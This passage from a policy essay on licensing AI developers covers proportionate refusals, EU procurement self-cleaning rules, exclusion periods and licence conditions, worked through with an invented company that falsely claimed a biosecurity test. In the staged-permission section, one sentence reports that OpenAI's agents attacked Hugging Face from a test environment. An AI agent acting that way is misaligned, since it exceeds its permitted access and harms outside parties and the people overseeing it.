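Even a lawful refusal can be too harsh. Officials should first ask whether the refusal would reduce the risk at all, then whether a milder measure would reduce it as much. They should compare the remaining benefit with the harm to the company and its customers only after answering both questions. The regulator in Antonelli's case could have banned him from one type of estate agency work, or from working in one part of the country. An AI authority could similarly refuse a company permission to release models that can provide dangerous biological information while letting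 it sell a translation service.

A regulator could also limit how long a refusal lasts. In *Barsky v. Board of Regents* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a six-month suspension for a New York doctor convicted in another jurisdiction of something that was not a crime in New York and involved no "moral turpitude". A licensing board can evidently respond to conduct that its own state doesn't forbid, and a short suspension is easier to defend in such a case than a lifetime ban.

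The British act is a good model for the procedure. The regulator had to tell Antonelli what order it proposed and on what grounds, and give him at least 21 days to respond in writing or ask for a hearing. It then had to consider any response and state its reasons, including the facts it relied on. He could appeal to a government minister, and then to the courts on points of law.

The regulator carelessly changed its reason for the ban. It proposed the ban because the arson was a crime of violence, then imposed it because the arson was a crime of dishonesty. The judges accepted this because the conviction was the same and Antonelli had never responded to the notice anyway. An AI authority should be stricter and send a new notice if it changes the accusation. A company that sent its staffing records to answer a charge of carelessness would still need to explain what its managers knew if the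 charge became deceit.

The statute should provide for an appeal, because the Constitution may not guarantee one. In *Reetz v. Michigan* (1903), a case about a board that registered doctors, the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process doesn't require an appeal. Federal administrative law usually lets a company challenge an agency's decision in court, but Congress can restrict that. The statute should also specify whether existing products can stay on sale during the appeal, because a developer that goes two years without customers may no longer have a viable business even if it wins.

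### Proving that the fault is repaired

Under Article 57 of the EU procurement directive (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated version), a company can avoid exclusion by a public buyer if it proves that it has become reliable, which EU procurement law calls self-cleaning. The company must have paid or promised compensation for any damage, explained the facts fully by actively cooperating with investigators, and taken concrete technical, organisational and personnel measures to prevent a repeat. The buyer considers how serious the misconduct was and must give reasons if it finds the measures insufficient.

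| What EU law asks for | What an AI developer could show | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Refunds for customers who relied on a false safety claim; if nobody lost money, the missing test, run and published at the company's expense | An apology |
| Cooperation with investigators | Dated test logs, messages, and the names of those who took the decision | A summary by the company's own lawyers |
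| Technical measures | Release software that blocks a launch until someone has filed the signed test results | A reminder to staff |
| Organisational measures | A safety team that reports to the board and can delay a launch | A committee with no power over launch dates |
| Personnel measures | The manager who ordered the concealment no longer approves releases | The dismissal of a junior engineer |

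Compensation is the hardest item to apply to AI developers, because a missed safety evaluation often has no identifiable victim. Running the evaluation late at least gives the public what the company promised, and it may reveal a danger in a model that people are still using.

The EU's Court of Justice requires a company that joined a cartel to cooperate with the public buyer as well as with the competition authority that fined it, according to Fieldfisher's *Public contracting authorities may demand evidence despite cooperation in the fine proceedings*. The buyer may demand only what is "absolutely necessary" for judging the company's reliability. Under the same rules, an AI developer that had already opened its files to a state attorney general would still have to answer the licensing authority, but the authority couldn't demand trade secrets it didn't need to judge the developer's reliability.

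A buyer may also require companies to submit evidence of reform on their own initiative, according to JD Supra's report on a 2021 ruling. For AI licences, the application form could ask for this evidence. A buyer cannot exclude a company merely because another public body ended a contract with it. Loyens & Loeff's *Honesty is the best policy when completing the European Single Procurement Document* explains that the buyer must judge for itself whether the facts are serious enough to justify exclusion.

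#### How long a breach should count

If a company does nothing to reform, the directive allows it to be excluded for up to five years from a final conviction on the mandatory grounds and up to three years from the "relevant event" on the discretionary grounds, unless a court has set another period. Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU gives guidance on self-cleaning in relation to competition law infringements* reports that, for a cartel, the three years start when the competition authority gives its decision, not when the cartel ends.

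An AI authority should copy that starting point for concealed breaches. If the period began with the concealment, a company that hid a skipped test for three years would escape exclusion. Officials would have to act promptly on hidden breaches, because every month of delay would lengthen the company's exclusion. For a breach that the company disclosed at once, the period could begin on the day of disclosure.

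Lawsuits can also shorten an exclusion. In a Spanish railway cartel case described by Sanchez-Graells, one company won a court order in July 2019 that suspended its ban while it challenged the decision made that March. The three-year period kept running during the suspension, so any exclusion that might follow would be shorter. A statute could avoid this by pausing the period while a ban is suspended.

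The EU may restrict self-cleaning, which lets a company escape exclusion by reforming. A leaked draft of new procurement rules would have allowed it only on the discretionary grounds, so it would no longer have helped a company with a corruption conviction, for example (Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026)). Grave professional misconduct, the ground closest to a broken safety promise, would presumably have stayed open to self-cleaning if it remained discretionary. The European Commission has since formally proposed replacing the directive. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and would not apply until two years after entering into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*.

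### When every applicant has breaches

An AI authority would have only a handful of leading applicants. If any proven breach meant refusal, it would have to refuse Anthropic over a round of evaluations that finished three days late, even though Anthropic reported the delay itself. It would also have to refuse xAI over its late framework. Its decisions on Google and OpenAI would depend on how officials read a few disputed sentences. The licences would go to newcomers that had never made any safety commitments, some perhaps founded by people who had just left the refused companies.

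A legislature that wants to halt the development of advanced AI should vote for a halt openly rather than rely on every licence application failing. People who want a halt might welcome that outcome, and their view has some merit, since a fitness test that somebody always has to pass isn't much of a test. But a record of late reports is a poor reason for so large a decision, and the refused companies' models would still be available in countries that didn't require the licence.

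The opposite danger is that the largest developers become too important to refuse. If hospitals, banks and government departments all depend on one company's models, officials will find reasons to excuse its breaches, and both the company and smaller applicants will notice.

The authority could let a company keep selling its existing products under supervision while refusing permission for new and more powerful models. Customers would keep the products they rely on, and the company would still lose something it badly wanted. If an existing model is itself dangerous, however, the authority should stop it regardless of who uses it.

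Under EU procurement law, member states may, in exceptional cases, let a buyer use a company it would otherwise have to exclude, if public health or another overriding public interest requires it. An AI statute could include a similar exception. For example, an AI authority could grant a one-year waiver to keep a hospital system running while the hospital found another supplier. The authority should publish its reasons, limit the waiver to the service people need, and set an end date. Otherwise, big companies would routinely receive waivers.

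Officials should decide which breaches will lead to refusal before they know which developers have committed them. A developer with no track record could start with a limited licence and build a record under it.

### Conditions that fit the fault

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter would impose the same terms on every company. Her office calls them "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry", and companies would have to comply continuously, under round-the-clock federal oversight. Conditions aimed at one company's weakness, by contrast, can be lighter for developers with good records, but officials first have to work out what went wrong.

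A resident evaluator suits a company that has hidden something. The evaluator works inside the developer, watches the tests as they happen and reads the raw results, which makes it hard for managers to report a test that was never run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants. An AI evaluator would need access to unreleased models and the right to report to the authority without the company's permission. The authority should pay the evaluator's salary, perhaps from a levy on all developers, and rotate evaluators every couple of years so that they don't come to see themselves as the company's colleagues.

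Baker Botts writes that under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A skipped test on a model that turned out to be harmless might never meet that description. If the concern is the developer's honesty, the licence should require the evaluator to report any departure from the agreed tests, dangerous or not.

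Executive certification is a cheaper condition. A named executive signs a statement that the company completed certain tests on certain dates, and faces personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one. This makes it harder for managers to say later that they thought somebody else had checked. The statement should cover facts, because nobody can honestly certify that a model is safe in every circumstance. An executive can still sign without knowing whether the statement is true, and may avoid asking questions, so the licence could require a record of what the executive checked before signing.

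Under staged permission, a company might first run the model internally, then offer it to a few hundred vetted customers, and release it generally only if both stages go well. A mistake then affects fewer people, and the authority sees how the company behaves under real rules. Supervision must begin before the model reaches its first customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, long before any question of a public launch. The licence should also specify what the company must show to reach the next stage and how soon officials must answer. Otherwise, a hostile administration could keep a developer waiting indefinitely without ever refusing it.

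### One application, from findings to decision

Cedar, another invented company, applies for a licence to release a new model. The model and its safeguards pass the authority's tests. The licensing law is a year old, and everything in Cedar's record happened before it. After hearing from the company, officials make four findings:

1. Cedar published one safety report five weeks late. It announced the delay before the deadline and met the new date.
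2. It published another report seven weeks late and again gave notice. The cause was the same both times, an evaluation team with too few people.
3. It shortened the time it promised to outside testers before each release from 30 days to 14. It announced the change two months ahead and gave reasons, and it had no release planned in that period.
4. It claimed in a safety report that an outside laboratory had tested whether its model would help to make a biological weapon. The laboratory had never run the test. Emails show that the head of product cancelled it to save time and approved the claim anyway.

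The two late reports are breaches, but they share a cause and Cedar hid neither, so officials treat them as a single minor problem. The revision is not a breach, but it reduced protection somewhat, which is a reason to check that 14 days is enough for a proper test.

The false claim is far more serious because it concerned one of the worst dangers, a senior manager knew about it, and users were relying on a test that didn't exist. Cedar has only a weak objection about retroactivity here, since misleading customers could already have been unlawful.

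Cedar then offers evidence of reform. It paid the laboratory to run the missing test, which the model passed, and published the result. It also gave officials the emails when they asked and hired four more evaluators. But the head of product still approves every release, and no one outside that department can stop a launch.

| Option | Result for Cedar | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal for any breach | Refused; the first late report is enough | Proof that neither report was late and that the laboratory did run the test |
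| Automatic refusal for concealment only | Refused | Emails showing that the head of product believed the test had taken place |
| Rebuttable presumption | Refused for now, because Cedar has not dealt with the person responsible | A new head of releases and a safety team that can stop a launch |
| One weighted factor | Uncertain; the sound model and one serious deception pull in opposite directions | A second concealed breach, or convincing reform |
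| Conditions | Licensed for a limited release under supervision | A false statement to the authority during the application |
| No weight | Licensed | A failed test of the new model |

The same record can lead to refusal, conditions or no action, depending on which rule officials apply. The result can also depend on who discovers the problem first. If Cedar had discovered the false claim itself and corrected it within days, most officials using the weighted approach would probably license the company.

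A limited licence seems the most reasonable outcome if the statute allows individual conditions and the authority can enforce them. The licence would bar the head of product from approving releases. A resident evaluator would watch the biological tests, and another executive would certify that they took place. Cedar could serve 500 vetted customers for six months before asking for a general release. To address the two delays, it would have to publish each safety report before the release it covers. Its existing products would stay on sale.

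Whether that is safe enough depends mostly on the evaluator. In the invented figures used earlier, a concealed breach raised the chance that a company would evade its licence from 30% to about 77%. To bring Cedar's chance of evasion back to 30%, the conditions would have to prevent roughly 61% of evasions (1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.77). An evaluator with full access to the test logs might prevent that many, but one who had to book a visit through the head of product would not, and the authority should then refuse the licence.

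If Cedar accepted the conditions and then misled the evaluator, it would be repeating its earlier conduct, this time in breach of a legal duty of which it had full notice. Officials could then revoke the licence without relying on anything that happened before the law existed.
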